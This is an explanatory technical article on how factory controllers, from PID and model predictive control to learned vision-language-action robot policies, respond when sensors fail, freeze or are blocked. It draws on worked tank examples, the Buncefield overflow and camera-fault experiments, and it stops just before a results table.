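# Learned controllers in factories and industrial robots when sensors fail or are deliberately blocked

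## How factory controllers use sensors, and how sensors fail

A controller is a device or program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, valves or heaters. Most factories use classical controllers, which follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller, or policy, gets its rule from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its commands match recorded examples or score well in a simulation. Learned controllers now move some robot arms in factories and warehouses and, more rarely, set valves in chemical plants.

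Either kind of controller gets information about the plant only through sensors. Lenses gather dust, cables break, and people sometimes cover a sensor on purpose. The machine's response depends first on how the controller handles a wrong or missing reading. If the controller handles it badly, the outcome depends on the surrounding checks that might catch the fault and the protective systems that can stop the machine whatever the controller does.

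### The control loop

In one kind of robot cell, an arm takes metal parts out of a bin and loads them into a milling machine. One camera hangs above the bin and another sits on the arm's wrist. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and the drives measure the current each motor draws. Engineers call these measurements of a robot's own state proprioception. The controller takes in the images and the joint angles, computes a movement and sends it to the motors. The arm's movement changes the images, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

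A heated tank in a chemical plant works on the same principle, but more slowly. Liquid flows in and out continuously. A transmitter measures the level and a probe measures the temperature, and the controller uses these readings to set the inlet valve and the heater.

Each command changes the next reading, so an error carries into later readings. A program that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph, but a controller that misjudges one image sends the arm to the wrong place, and the next image is taken from there. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) regard this feedback as a fundamental difference between robotics and language and vision tasks, which use static data.

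### Types of controller and their inputs

The commonest classical controller is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It takes the error e, the difference between the desired value (the setpoint) and the measured one, and computes

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where u is the command and the three constants weight the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A PID loop on the tank's level receives a single number, the level reading, and compares it with a setpoint. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, report that PID dominates regulatory control, the layer of a plant's automation that holds temperatures, levels and flows at their setpoints.

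Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead. Lee, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, write the model as a pair of equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and y(k) = h(x(k))

Here x is the internal state of the plant at time step k, u the command and y the output. For each candidate series of commands, the controller predicts the outputs over a fixed horizon and adds up a penalty that grows with the squared distance between output and target and with the size of the commands. It looks for the series with the lowest penalty that stays within the limits, e.g. a maximum level in the tank. It applies only the first command, then plans again from the new state. Because every prediction starts from the current state, MPC needs an accurate estimate of it, usually computed from several sensors together.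 Lee and colleagues point out that conventional MPC formulations are typically deterministic and neglect sensor noise, so they tend to treat this estimate as exact. Lee and colleagues still consider PID the right choice for most simple systems.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, in a simulator or on the plant. The algorithm tries commands, records a penalty for each step and adjusts the policy to lower the expected total. Formally, the policy π assigns to each state x a probability distribution over commands u. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a reactor whose state is its temperature and concentration and whose commands set the coolant flow and reactant feed. In their example, high coolant flow takes the reactor from medium to low temperature with 90% probability and leaves it at medium with 10%. Once trained, the simplest kind of policy does no planning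 and only converts the current readings into a command. Some designs add past readings to the input, as Ma and colleagues did for a polymerisation process in which commands take effect late. The usual framework for constrained reinforcement learning keeps to limits only on average, which Bloor and colleagues call insufficient for most engineering systems.

An imitation-learned policy copies an expert. For the robot cell, a person steers the arm through the task dozens of times while a computer records the images, the joint angles and the person's commands. Training then fits a model to reproduce the commands from the images and angles. The expert does not have to be human. In one case that Bloor and colleagues describe, researchers inferred a policy for a crystallisation process from the behaviour of an MPC controller.

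A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, often together with proprioception, and outputs robot movements. VLAs are the best-known members of the class that Kube and colleagues call robotic foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks and robots. Wrong values are harder to spot in an image than in a level reading. A level reading has a plausible range, so an engineer can see at once that minus three metres is wrong. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and almost any value is plausible for each of them.

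Factories also use learned models for measurement. A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity that is hard to measure online, such as product quality, from easy measurements such as temperatures and flows. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judged soft sensing to be the most widespread use of machine learning in the process industries. A plant that uses only PID loops for control may therefore still act on a trained model's estimate, and a faulty thermometer that supplies the model's input will corrupt that estimate even when the soft sensor itself has no fault.

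### Sensors for production and sensors for protection

The cameras in the robot cell locate parts, while separate equipment protects people. This equipment may be a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams across the opening that stops the arm when something breaks a beam, or a laser scanner that scans the floor. The tank also has separate devices for control and protection. A level transmitter guides the inlet valve, and a switch near the rim shuts off the inflow if the liquid reaches it. Stopping the arm and shutting off the inflow are safety functions, which are protective actions that must work whatever the controller does.

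A failed production sensor usually causes a missed grasp, a broken tool or a batch outside its specification, so somebody notices. A failed light curtain can go unnoticed for months, because the cell keeps producing parts and the fault has no effect until a person walks in.

*Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) classifies 262 accident reports and separates sensor malfunctions from safeguarding failures. It treats sensor malfunctions as system failures, which can leave a robot unable to detect an intruder or cause it to misidentify a worker as an object. Safeguarding failures include missing protective stops and poor guarding. An accident can involve both. TechRound describes the death of a man in a South Korean produce plant, where a robot that sorted boxes of vegetables presumably mistook him for a box because of a sensor error. If that account is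 right, the sensor was there to find boxes, and even a sensor that did this perfectly would not replace a device that stops the arm when a person comes near.

Two developments make this separation harder to maintain. First, Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) reports that the shift to fenceless robots is accelerating and that risk assessment has become a critical bottleneck. The devices that replace a steel fence need cleaning and calibration, which the fence did not. Second, it is tempting to use one camera for both jobs. Even separate devices can fail together, as when a burst of oil mist clouds the picking camera and the scanner window in the same minute. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent sensors at once.

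### A measurement model and its departures

A simple equation describes what a working sensor delivers:

y = h(x) + b + n

The true state of the plant is x. The function h represents the physics by which the sensor turns a liquid level into an electric current or a scene into an image. The bias b is a systematic error, and the noise n is a random error that changes with every reading. In a healthy sensor, b is close to zero and n is small and averages out. The equation y = h(x) in the MPC model above omits both terms, a simplification that works as long as the sensor is healthy.

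Each of the common faults changes this equation in its own way.

| Fault | What reaches the controller | Example in the robot cell | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | h(x) plus a constant error | A forklift knocks the camera mount, and every part appears 8 mm too far left | A technician sets the zero point of the level transmitter wrongly |
| Drift | h(x) plus an error that grows over hours or months | Dust slowly dims the image | The temperature probe ages |
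| Freeze | An old reading, repeated as if it were current | The camera software keeps sending the last frame in its buffer | Sludge plugs the pressure tap behind the level transmitter |
| Blackout | No reading, or an all-black frame | A connector comes loose | A signal wire breaks |
| Intermittent loss | Normal readings with gaps | Constant bending wears a cable until contact fails in certain arm positions | Vibration loosens a terminal |
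| Delay | h of an earlier state | A congested network holds up the images | An analyser needs several minutes per sample |
| Partial occlusion | A reading that is right in one part and wrong in another | A worker's hand covers half the bin, or droplets of coolant mist settle on the lens | Foam hides part of the surface from a radar level gauge |

Lighting changes don't fit neatly into any of these rows. When the sun comes through a roof window, the camera and cable still work, but h has changed, so the same part in the same place produces a different image. Kube and colleagues list lighting variation, occlusion, dust and sensor degradation among the conditions that impair single-sensor systems. Like much of the literature they review, they propose combining several kinds of sensor.

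A delayed image is a less obvious fault than a black one, but it can cause large position errors. For collaborative robots, the lighter arms designed for work near people, Kube and colleagues give a median top speed of 1.1 metres per second and a median positioning accuracy of 0.05 millimetres. At that speed, an image that arrives a tenth of a second late shows the tool 11 centimetres from its current position, more than two thousand times the arm's own positioning error. Delay comes from the network and also from the time a large model takes to compute. McLeod (2026), in *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*, describes VLASH, an asynchronous method intended to reduce the delay from computation.

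A real fault can change type over time. For example, a worn cable drops occasional frames at first and later stops working. A person can cause most of these faults on purpose, e.g. by taping over a lens or replaying an old signal.

### Faults that announce themselves

Many plant instruments send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A tank's level sensor, for example, sends 4 when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. The range below 4 is left unused so that a broken wire, which drops the current to zero, can't be mistaken for an empty tank. A one-line check in the controller's software catches the fault within one cycle. The plant can then switch to a fallback (a simpler controller, a human operator or a stop) before anything acts on the bad value, and an alarm shows the maintenance crew which instrument to repair.

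Now suppose the transmitter freezes at 12 milliamperes, the signal for a half-full tank. The reading is within range and arrives on time, and the operator's screen shows the same false level that the controller receives. Finding the fault requires comparing the reading with something else, such as a second sensor or a level calculated from the inflow and outflow. The difference between the reading and the value expected from the comparison is called the residual. This method requires extra equipment or an extra model, and the residual takes time to build up, during which the controller keeps acting on the false level.

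Some camera failures are also easier to detect than others. A program can detect an all-black frame because its average brightness is near zero. The same test would miss a frozen frame, which can be a sharp, well-lit picture of a bin full of parts as it looked ten seconds earlier.

Learned controllers add another difficulty, because a sensor fault may go undetected unless someone has written a check for it. A neural network computes an output for any array of numbers of the right size, including the zeros that make up an all-black camera frame. Unless a separate test intercepts that frame, the policy will produce a movement from it just as it does from a good image. A blackout can therefore go unnoticed, even though it is the easiest fault for a classical loop with a range check to catch. Kube and colleagues cite a warning from the industrial literature that invalid readings can induce unpredictable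 outputs in learning-based systems, and researchers have since blanked and frozen the cameras of robot policies to measure the effect.

### Learned controllers in industry in 2026

Robot arms and humanoids account for most of the recent news. Google DeepMind's VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5 reached 96% success on 200 tasks in a proof-of-concept factory trial with Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026). Nomagic, which makes picking robots, uses a VLA in live warehouses and says that it halved the number of human interventions caused by the robots, according to Constantin's *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (2026). A promotional article, TMTPost's *擎仓机器人30天极速部署欧莱雅产线，轻量化VLA范式突破*, describes a Chinese company that put a lightweight VLA on a L'Oréal production line in 30 days. These figures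 measure speed and success in ordinary operation, not how well the robots work with a dirty lens.

Process plants have been slower to adopt learned controllers. In 2024, Lawrence and colleagues found reinforcement learning only in niche applications, although it has directly controlled some equipment, such as a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. Much of the research leaves the PID controller in place. Bloor and colleagues describe one approach that trains an agent on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune the controller of a new process, and another that builds the PID structure into the policy network. A "learned" loop in a chemical plant may therefore contain a PID controller and respond to a bad sensor reading as that controller would.

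Kube and colleagues tried to measure how much of this technology is ready for factories. They drew up 149 criteria from the industrial literature, covering the models as well as the software and documentation around them, and applied them to the publications on 324 robot models. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to make the 48,276 judgements, giving it one paper and one criterion at a time and instructing it to mark a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it.

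Gemini Robotics 1.5, an earlier version of the model in the factory trial, scored highest, meeting 18 of the 149 criteria (12%). About three quarters of the models met at least one criterion on adaptability, but only 17.2% met at least one on robustness and reliability, the group that includes faulty sensors, and only 3.4% met at least one on safety and compliance. Every paper contained some material relevant to accepting and combining different kinds of sensor, but only 11 of the 324 models fully met that criterion. Fourteen fully met the criterion for robustness to changes in the environment, and one fully met the criterion for real-time reactive safety.

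These scores are lower bounds. When experts rated three of the models by hand, their judgements agreed with the language model's in 96.6% of 447 cases, but the language model had missed 22.6% of the criteria that the experts considered met. The survey also covers only what researchers publish, and a company may have a camera check in its product that it never mentions in a paper. Several of the criteria, such as those on documentation, have little to do with sensors, so 12% is not a measure of readiness. The uneven distribution is harder to attribute to these limitations because it has hardly changed from year to year, with safety near the bottom every time.

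### What the accident records count

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo et al., 2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns. "Unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60% of the accidents and was the most common pattern in every period. Another pattern, sensor and signal communication errors, became more frequent in the later years.

The activations in the 60% figure were unexpected to the person, but the controller may have done exactly what its program prescribed. In the overlapping study by Guo and colleagues, a particularly common combination was a worker who entered a cell without locking out the power and a robot that could not detect a person and stop. The remedy there is a lock and a working protective sensor, and a better controller would not have helped much. Korean data show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk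 Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, of which 52% caught or crushed the victim and 36% were collisions. About 43% happened during maintenance, when people are inside the fence and may have switched off protective devices.

The records also do not show that robots are making factories more dangerous overall. ITIF (2025), a US think tank, summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries in which a 10% increase in robot density was associated with about 2% fewer injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, with the number falling by 51% over the period, and suggests that new safety standards contributed to the fall.

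All of these figures cover robots in general, most of which ran fixed programs. The Ohio claims end in 2020, before the first VLAs appeared. Newer records of the same kind would not distinguish learned controllers either, because nobody records the controller type. Suresh and colleagues worked from narratives of one to three sentences. They coded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but in 55% of the claims they could not tell whether there was a cage. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) studied 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports and likewise asked for more structured and detailed narratives. Until investigators record the controller type and sensor readings, evidence on learned controllers with failed sensors has to come from experiments.

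## What a classical controller does with a wrong or missing measurement

Anyone who knows the plant can predict much of a classical controller's response to a wrong or missing measurement without an experiment. For example, they can put a false reading into the controller's written rule and calculate what the valve will do.

### A tank with a frozen level reading

For example, a tank is 4 metres tall with a cross-section A of 1 square metre, and liquid leaves it at a constant rate. A PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term, sets the inflow to try to hold the level at 2 metres. Its integral gain Ki is 0.05, which means that an error of one metre raises the inflow by 0.05 cubic metres per minute for every minute the error lasts.

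Engineers include the integral term because a proportional term alone leaves a permanent error. If the outflow increases permanently, the tank needs a permanent increase in inflow, but a proportional term supplies extra inflow only while the level is too low. The integral term keeps increasing the inflow until the error is zero, then holds the inflow at that rate.

All of this depends on a reading that responds to the inflow. Suppose sludge plugs the transmitter's pressure tap when the level is 0.02 metres below the setpoint and inflow happens to equal outflow. From then on the error e is always 0.02 metres. The proportional term stays constant, but the integral term keeps growing, and after t minutes the inflow exceeds the outflow by Ki·e·t. Dividing by A gives the speed at which the level rises, and integrating that speed over time gives the total rise:

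Δh = Ki·e·t² / 2A

With these numbers, the true level passes the setpoint after a little over six minutes. It has risen 5 centimetres after ten minutes, 45 centimetres after half an hour and 1.8 metres after an hour. The surface is then 22 centimetres below the rim, and the tank overflows less than four minutes later. The operator's screen shows a level 2 centimetres below the setpoint the whole time. If the reading freezes 2 centimetres above the setpoint instead, the tank almost empties in an hour.

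If the reading freezes exactly at the setpoint, the error is zero and the controller holds the inflow where it is. The level then stays correct as long as the outflow does not change, which could be days. Once the outflow drops by, say, 10 litres per minute, the level climbs by a centimetre a minute, or 60 centimetres in an hour. The rise is now steady instead of accelerating, because the controller no longer adds to the imbalance, though it doesn't correct it either.

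A reading that drops to zero produces an error of 2 metres, a hundred times larger than in the first case. Since the rise grows with the square of time, the integral term alone now needs six minutes to raise the level by the same 1.8 metres. The proportional term acts immediately. With a proportional gain of 0.5 cubic metres per minute per metre, a reasonable value for this tank, it increases the inflow by almost a cubic metre per minute. In practice the inlet valve would soon be fully open, and the capacity of the pipe would limit how fast the tank fills.

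A large sensor fault does damage faster than a small one, but a range check can catch it. A reading frozen 2 centimetres from its target is harder to detect because it looks like good control.

### Skipping a missing measurement

A PI controller has no expectation of what the next reading should be. A state estimator does. The most widely used one is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state from a model and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. For a single quantity x, the model is

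x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w and y(k) = x(k) + v

where w is a random disturbance with variance Q and v is measurement noise with variance R. Known inputs, such as a metered inflow, simply go into the prediction. If P is the variance of the error in the estimate x̂, and a minus sign marks values before the correction, each cycle has two steps:

Prediction: x̂⁻ = a·x̂ and P⁻ = a²·P + Q

Correction: x̂ = x̂⁻ + γ·K·(y − x̂⁻) and P = P⁻ − γ·K·P⁻, with K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

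The flag γ is 1 if a reading arrived and 0 if it did not. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues derived this form in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* by replacing the missing reading with a dummy whose variance goes to infinity. An infinitely noisy reading gets no weight, so the filter leaves its prediction uncorrected.

For the tank, a equals 1, so every missed reading adds Q to the variance P. If the sensor gives one reading a minute with noise of about 10 millimetres, and the model is off by about 5 millimetres per minute, the standard error of the estimate settles at 6 millimetres while the sensor works. After an hour without readings it grows to 39 millimetres, which is still good enough to run the tank. This figure assumes that the model's errors are independent from one minute to the next. A flowmeter that always reads 1 litre per minute too high shifts the estimate by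 60 millimetres in the same hour, and P does not include this error.

Missing readings do more harm when the process is unstable. Sinopoli and colleagues give an example with a = −1.25, in which any deviation grows by a quarter at each step. They prove that the expected error variance stays finite only if the share of readings that arrive exceeds a critical value, which for a single unstable quantity is 1 − 1/a², here 0.36. In their simulations, the estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived, but not when 40% did. A reactor whose temperature can run away is closer to this example than to the tank, for which the critical value is zero.

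The theorem assumes each loss is an independent random event, as does *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010). This assumption fits a patchy radio link better than a cut cable, after which no readings arrive. With a = −1.25, ten missed readings in a row multiply the initial variance by 87, not counting new disturbances.

When a reading freezes, values keep arriving, so γ stays at 1 and the formula weights them as fresh measurements. Suppose the true level rises by 10 millimetres a minute and the filter receives correct values for both flows. Each minute the prediction rises by 10 millimetres, then the correction pulls it back towards the frozen value. With the noise figures above, K is 0.39 and the estimate settles 16 millimetres above the frozen reading. The true level rises 600 millimetres in an hour, while the calculated standard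 error stays at 6 millimetres. The correct variance for a frozen reading would be infinite, as it is for a missing one, but the formula still uses R.

The fault does show in the residuals. In normal operation they scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 13 millimetres, but here the reading is 26 millimetres below the prediction every minute. The basic filter does not check for this pattern, so a separate check has to detect it and set γ to zero. The filter then handles the frozen sensor as well as it handles a disconnected one.

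### What MPC inherits from its estimator

If a check has flagged the level reading as missing, MPC can keep planning from the estimator's predictions alone, at least for a while. But conventional MPC treats the estimate as exact, so the growing variance P doesn't affect the plan. After an hour without readings, the controller will steer as close to the maximum level as it did in the first minute.

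An unflagged frozen reading causes more trouble, because of the way MPC removes permanent errors. No model matches its plant perfectly, and a controller that trusted its model would settle slightly off target. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026), in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, describe a common misconception that calculating changes in the command, instead of the command itself, is enough to give MPC integral action. What actually provides it is an extra quantity in the model, a constant disturbance d that the estimator continually revises to explain the gap between predictions and readings. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) gives the standard form:

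x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + Bd·d(k), d(k+1) = d(k), y(k) = C·x(k) + Cd·d(k)

The matrix A here describes the plant's dynamics and has nothing to do with the cross-section of the tank. The designer chooses Bd and Cd, which determine whether the disturbance acts on the plant or on the reading. The estimator can work out both x and d only if the plant is observable without the disturbance and

rank [A − I, Bd ; C, Cd] = number of states + number of disturbances

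The tank has one state, the level, and A and C both equal 1. If the designer assumes that the disturbance is an offset in the reading (Bd = 0, Cd = 1), the matrix is [0, 0 ; 1, 1]. Its rank is 1, but the condition requires 2. A sensor that reads 5 centimetres too high will always give the same readings as an accurate sensor on a tank that is 5 centimetres fuller. If the disturbance is an unmeasured flow such as a leak (Bd = 1, Cd = 0), the matrix is [0, 1 ; 1, 0], its rank is 2, and the estimator can find the leak from the trend in the level. Heinze Faro and colleagues state the general restriction that an output disturbance cannot be distinguished from a plant's own integrating behaviour.

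An MPC controller for the tank therefore has to attribute any mismatch to a flow. If the reading freezes 2 centimetres below the setpoint, the controller raises the inflow, the reading does not change, and the estimator can only attribute this to a leak that removes exactly the extra liquid. The controller then adds more inflow to offset the supposed leak and close the 2-centimetre gap. The reading still does not change, so the estimated leak grows and the inflow climbs step by step, much as it did under the PI controller. A maximum level in the MPC's constraints does not prevent this, because the controller checks that limit against predicted levels, which start from the false estimate.

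A better disturbance model would not solve this. Heinze Faro and colleagues explain that in linear MPC, the number of disturbances must equal the number of measured outputs. With fewer disturbances, an offset can remain, and with more, the estimator can't tell them apart. A controller with one level transmitter can therefore use only one disturbance to explain the readings, and the designer chooses it before the fault occurs.

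Industrial products have long worked on this principle. A vendor survey by Qin and Badgwell (2003) counted about 4,500 linear MPC applications in 1999. Five of the six linear products in the survey corrected their predictions with a constant or integrating output disturbance, and only Shell's SMOC used a Kalman filter. The survey is old, but the 2026 paper builds on the same idea for a newer kind of predictive controller that uses recorded plant data in place of a fitted model.

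### Calculating the lost reading

Once the failed sensor has been identified, the control system can try to calculate the missing value from the other sensors. Blanke and colleagues (2016), in *Fault Accommodation and Reconfiguration Methods*, distinguish between accommodation, which adjusts the controller's parameters to a slightly altered plant, and reconfiguration, which changes the signals that the loop uses. A dead sensor breaks the loop, so it calls for reconfiguration. They recommend keeping the existing controller unchanged and inserting a block between it and the plant because, they argue, the old control law contains knowledge from the design process that no plant model includes.

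For a lost sensor this block is a virtual sensor. It runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects it with the sensors that still work:

dx̂/dt = A·x̂ + B·u + L·(yf − Cf·x̂)

yc = P·yf + (C − P·Cf)·x̂

Here yf contains the remaining readings, and Cf is the matrix C with the failed sensor's row set to zero. The gain L determines how strongly the remaining readings correct the model. The matrix P, which is not the variance of the Kalman filter, sets the mix of measured and calculated values in yc, the signal sent to the controller. *Fault Tolerant Control of Power Systems in presence of Sensor Failure* (2015) suggests a simple choice for P, the identity matrix with a zero in the failed sensor's row. Good readings then pass through unchanged, and the model fills in the missing one.

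The method works if the remaining sensors' readings over time, together with the known commands, determine every state of the plant. A plant that meets this condition is called observable through those sensors. Engineers can test a linear plant with n states by stacking the matrices Cf, Cf·A, Cf·A² and so on up to Cf·Aⁿ⁻¹ and checking that the result has rank n.

The single tank fails this test as soon as its only level sensor does. A computer can still add up inflow and outflow from the last good level, but no reading is left to correct the sum, and an error in the starting value never shrinks. Adding a second tank can change that. If a pipe near the bottom connects two tanks of 1 square metre each, and the flow through it is k·(h1 − h2), the first level follows from the second:

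h1 = h2 + (dh2/dt + qout)/k

where qout is the outflow from the second tank. The calculation also works in the other direction, because the level in tank 2 affects how fast tank 1 drains. But if tank 1 pours into tank 2 from above, its level is the same whether tank 2 is full or empty, and a failed sensor on tank 2 has no virtual replacement. Whether a plant can survive the loss of a sensor may thus depend on where somebody put a pipe. Hou, Xiong and Patton (2002), in *Observer Design for a Three-Tank System*, reconstructed a missing water level in a three-tank process from one or two other measurements and confirmed on real data that their estimates converged satisfactorily.

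Even a successful reconfiguration typically slows the loop's response to disturbances, because a disturbance must first show up in the remaining sensors. Blanke and colleagues prove for linear plants that the reconfigured loop is stable if the original loop and the observer both are, and that it follows setpoint changes exactly as before once the observer's initial error has died away. The proof assumes that a diagnostic algorithm has already identified the fault.

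A recent simulation combines detection and replacement for a PID loop. Irfan, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Design of a fault-tolerant control system for a centrifugal pump-based level control*, simulated a pump that holds a tank at 1.4 metres and set the level sensor's output to zero after 50 seconds. Their virtual sensor is a regression formula with no dynamics:

level = 3.81 − 0.026065·(pump speed) + 1.38·(discharge pressure)

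When the reading differed from the calculated level by more than a threshold, the system passed the calculated level to the PID controller instead. The level signal recovered in about 2 milliseconds, and control continued. However, the test was easy because Irfan and colleagues fitted the formula to normal runs of the same simulated plant, allowed only one faulty sensor at a time, and tried only the stuck-at-zero fault, which produces a difference as large as the level itself. A reading frozen near 1.4 metres would start with a difference close to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that linear regression is often accurate only within a small range, and a tank that drifts towards overflow may leave that range.

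### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The most detailed official account of the causes is *Buncefield* (2011), an investigation report by the Competent Authority, the two UK regulators responsible for major hazard sites. Supervisors, rather than an automatic controller, managed the inflow by watching a gauge and responding to its alarms. The case therefore shows how a stuck reading affects human operators and the backup protection.

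A pipeline had been delivering petrol since 18:50 the evening before to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the level display went flat while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three alarms all used the same reading, which had stopped below the lowest alarm level, so none went off. Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37. Drivers and passers-by noticed a white cloud, which spread until it was about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday, and the fire burned for five days.

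In terms of the tank example, the reading froze and the inflow did not depend on it. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline would have added about 1,400 cubic metres between the freeze and the overflow. The actual amount was probably higher, because the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without the supervisors' knowledge. A flow reading would have exposed the fault, but their control room had none for this pipeline, so they could only infer the rate from how fast the stuck gauge showed the tank filling. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level stood still during filling.

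The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Because nobody recorded these faults consistently, the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

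An independent high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarms, should have closed the pipeline valves whatever the gauge showed. When the tank's floating deck reached the switch, it was supposed to lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and trip an electrical contact. Technicians could test the contact by using an outside lever to raise the magnet. The lever could also move down, because the same switch could be used to detect low levels. With the lever down, a switch installed for high levels could not operate.

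A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's importance clear, and Motherwell's staff left it off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever either stayed in the disabled position after each test or was free to drop into it, so a routine test that confirmed the contact worked could also leave the switch disabled.

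The gauge and the switch used separate mechanisms, and no single physical event disabled both, but they shared a contractor and a site management that tolerated known faults. According to the Competent Authority, the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, so each device's faults made the site more dependent on the other. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. In 2010 a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs. TAV has since added a pin that stops the lever from moving below the horizontal.

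## What a learned controller does when a camera is blocked or frozen

A learned controller also follows a fixed rule once its training has ended. The rule is a = π(o), where o is the observation (camera images, a written instruction and often proprioception) and a is the action, usually a short series of movements. In a large VLA, the rule is spread over billions of parameters, so an engineer can't tell from the parameters what the controller will do with a black image. Researchers find out by running the policy with a camera blacked out.

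### How a bad image becomes a movement

A neural network processes the zeros of a black frame like any other image. Unless the developers added an input value that means "invalid" and trained the policy to respond to it, the motors still receive a normal-looking command.

Many policies are also memoryless, which means that their actions depend only on the current observation. Suppose such a policy's only input is a camera above the bin, and the camera freezes on an image of the gripper just above a part. The policy receives the same image whether the gripper is still above the part, has picked it up or has missed it, so it keeps producing the same movement, or keeps drawing from the same range of movements if it is partly random. It can't detect that the image has stopped changing, because that requires a memory of earlier images. With a second camera or proprioception, the policy can distinguish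 the three situations if it has learned to use the extra input.

The size of the response is also hard to predict. In the tank example, a proportional gain of 0.5 turns a level error of 10 centimetres into an extra inflow of 0.05 cubic metres per minute, whatever the level. For a network, the equivalent of the gain is the smallest number L for which

|π(o) − π(o′)| ≤ L·|o − o′|

holds for every pair of observations. Multiplying the maximum gains of the individual layers gives a valid L, but it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it possibly can, and for a large network the product is usually far too big to be useful. Calculating the smallest L exactly is impractical.

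Even a small L would barely limit how much the action could change in a blackout. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and are typically about 0.5, blacking out a 224 by 224 colour image changes the observation by about 194 units. An L of only 0.01 would then allow the action to change by nearly 2, which is the whole range of a command scaled from −1 to 1. Some much smaller changes to the image also have large effects, such as a printed pattern an attacker designed to mislead the policy.

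### Which input the policy relies on

Losing a camera does harm only if the policy uses that camera, and this depends on training. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines policies that predict an expert's action by adding a visual and a proprioceptive contribution. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and expert actions, so each correction to the visual part is proportional to the remaining error. When a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, while the proprioceptive signal contains the gripper's opening as a single number. Training therefore removes most of the error through proprioception, and the small error that remains does little to improve the visual part.

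Lu and colleagues ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of a policy that also had proprioception. The substitution barely affected performance while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeably harmed it when the arm had to locate the base of the assembly, which requires vision. Overall, the policies with proprioception performed 15.8% worse than the vision-only ones.

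Larger models can instead rely more on the camera than on the reported arm pose. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent robot policies in 881,500 simulated episodes while disturbing the robot's hardware and set-up. At the middle of five severity levels, random errors in the arm pose reported to the policy left average success at 93%, the same as without a fault. Moving the scene camera to a new mount roughly halved it. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the nine, succeeded in 97% of episodes even when the reported pose was completely wrong. But when the low-level controller that moves the arm was given errors of 2 centimetres, the model's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. The policy could apparently get the arm's position from the camera images, whereas the low-level controller had no other source for it.

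The two studies used different models and training data, and neither can be used to predict which input a newly trained policy will favour. That preference matters when a sensor fails. A policy that relies on proprioception may keep moving smoothly after its camera fails and close its gripper where there is no part. One that relies on vision may be unaffected by a bad encoder reading but go off course as soon as the lens is covered.

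### Blackout and freeze compared

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed camera-fault experiments. The researchers tested two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a Franka Panda arm. Each policy received an instruction and images from a fixed scene camera and a wrist camera. The researchers trained one version of each model with proprioception and one without, and none of the training included blackouts.

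They then blacked out or froze one camera at a time while the other kept working. The table gives the share of tasks completed when the fault was present from the start of the episode. Each figure is based on 450 episodes.

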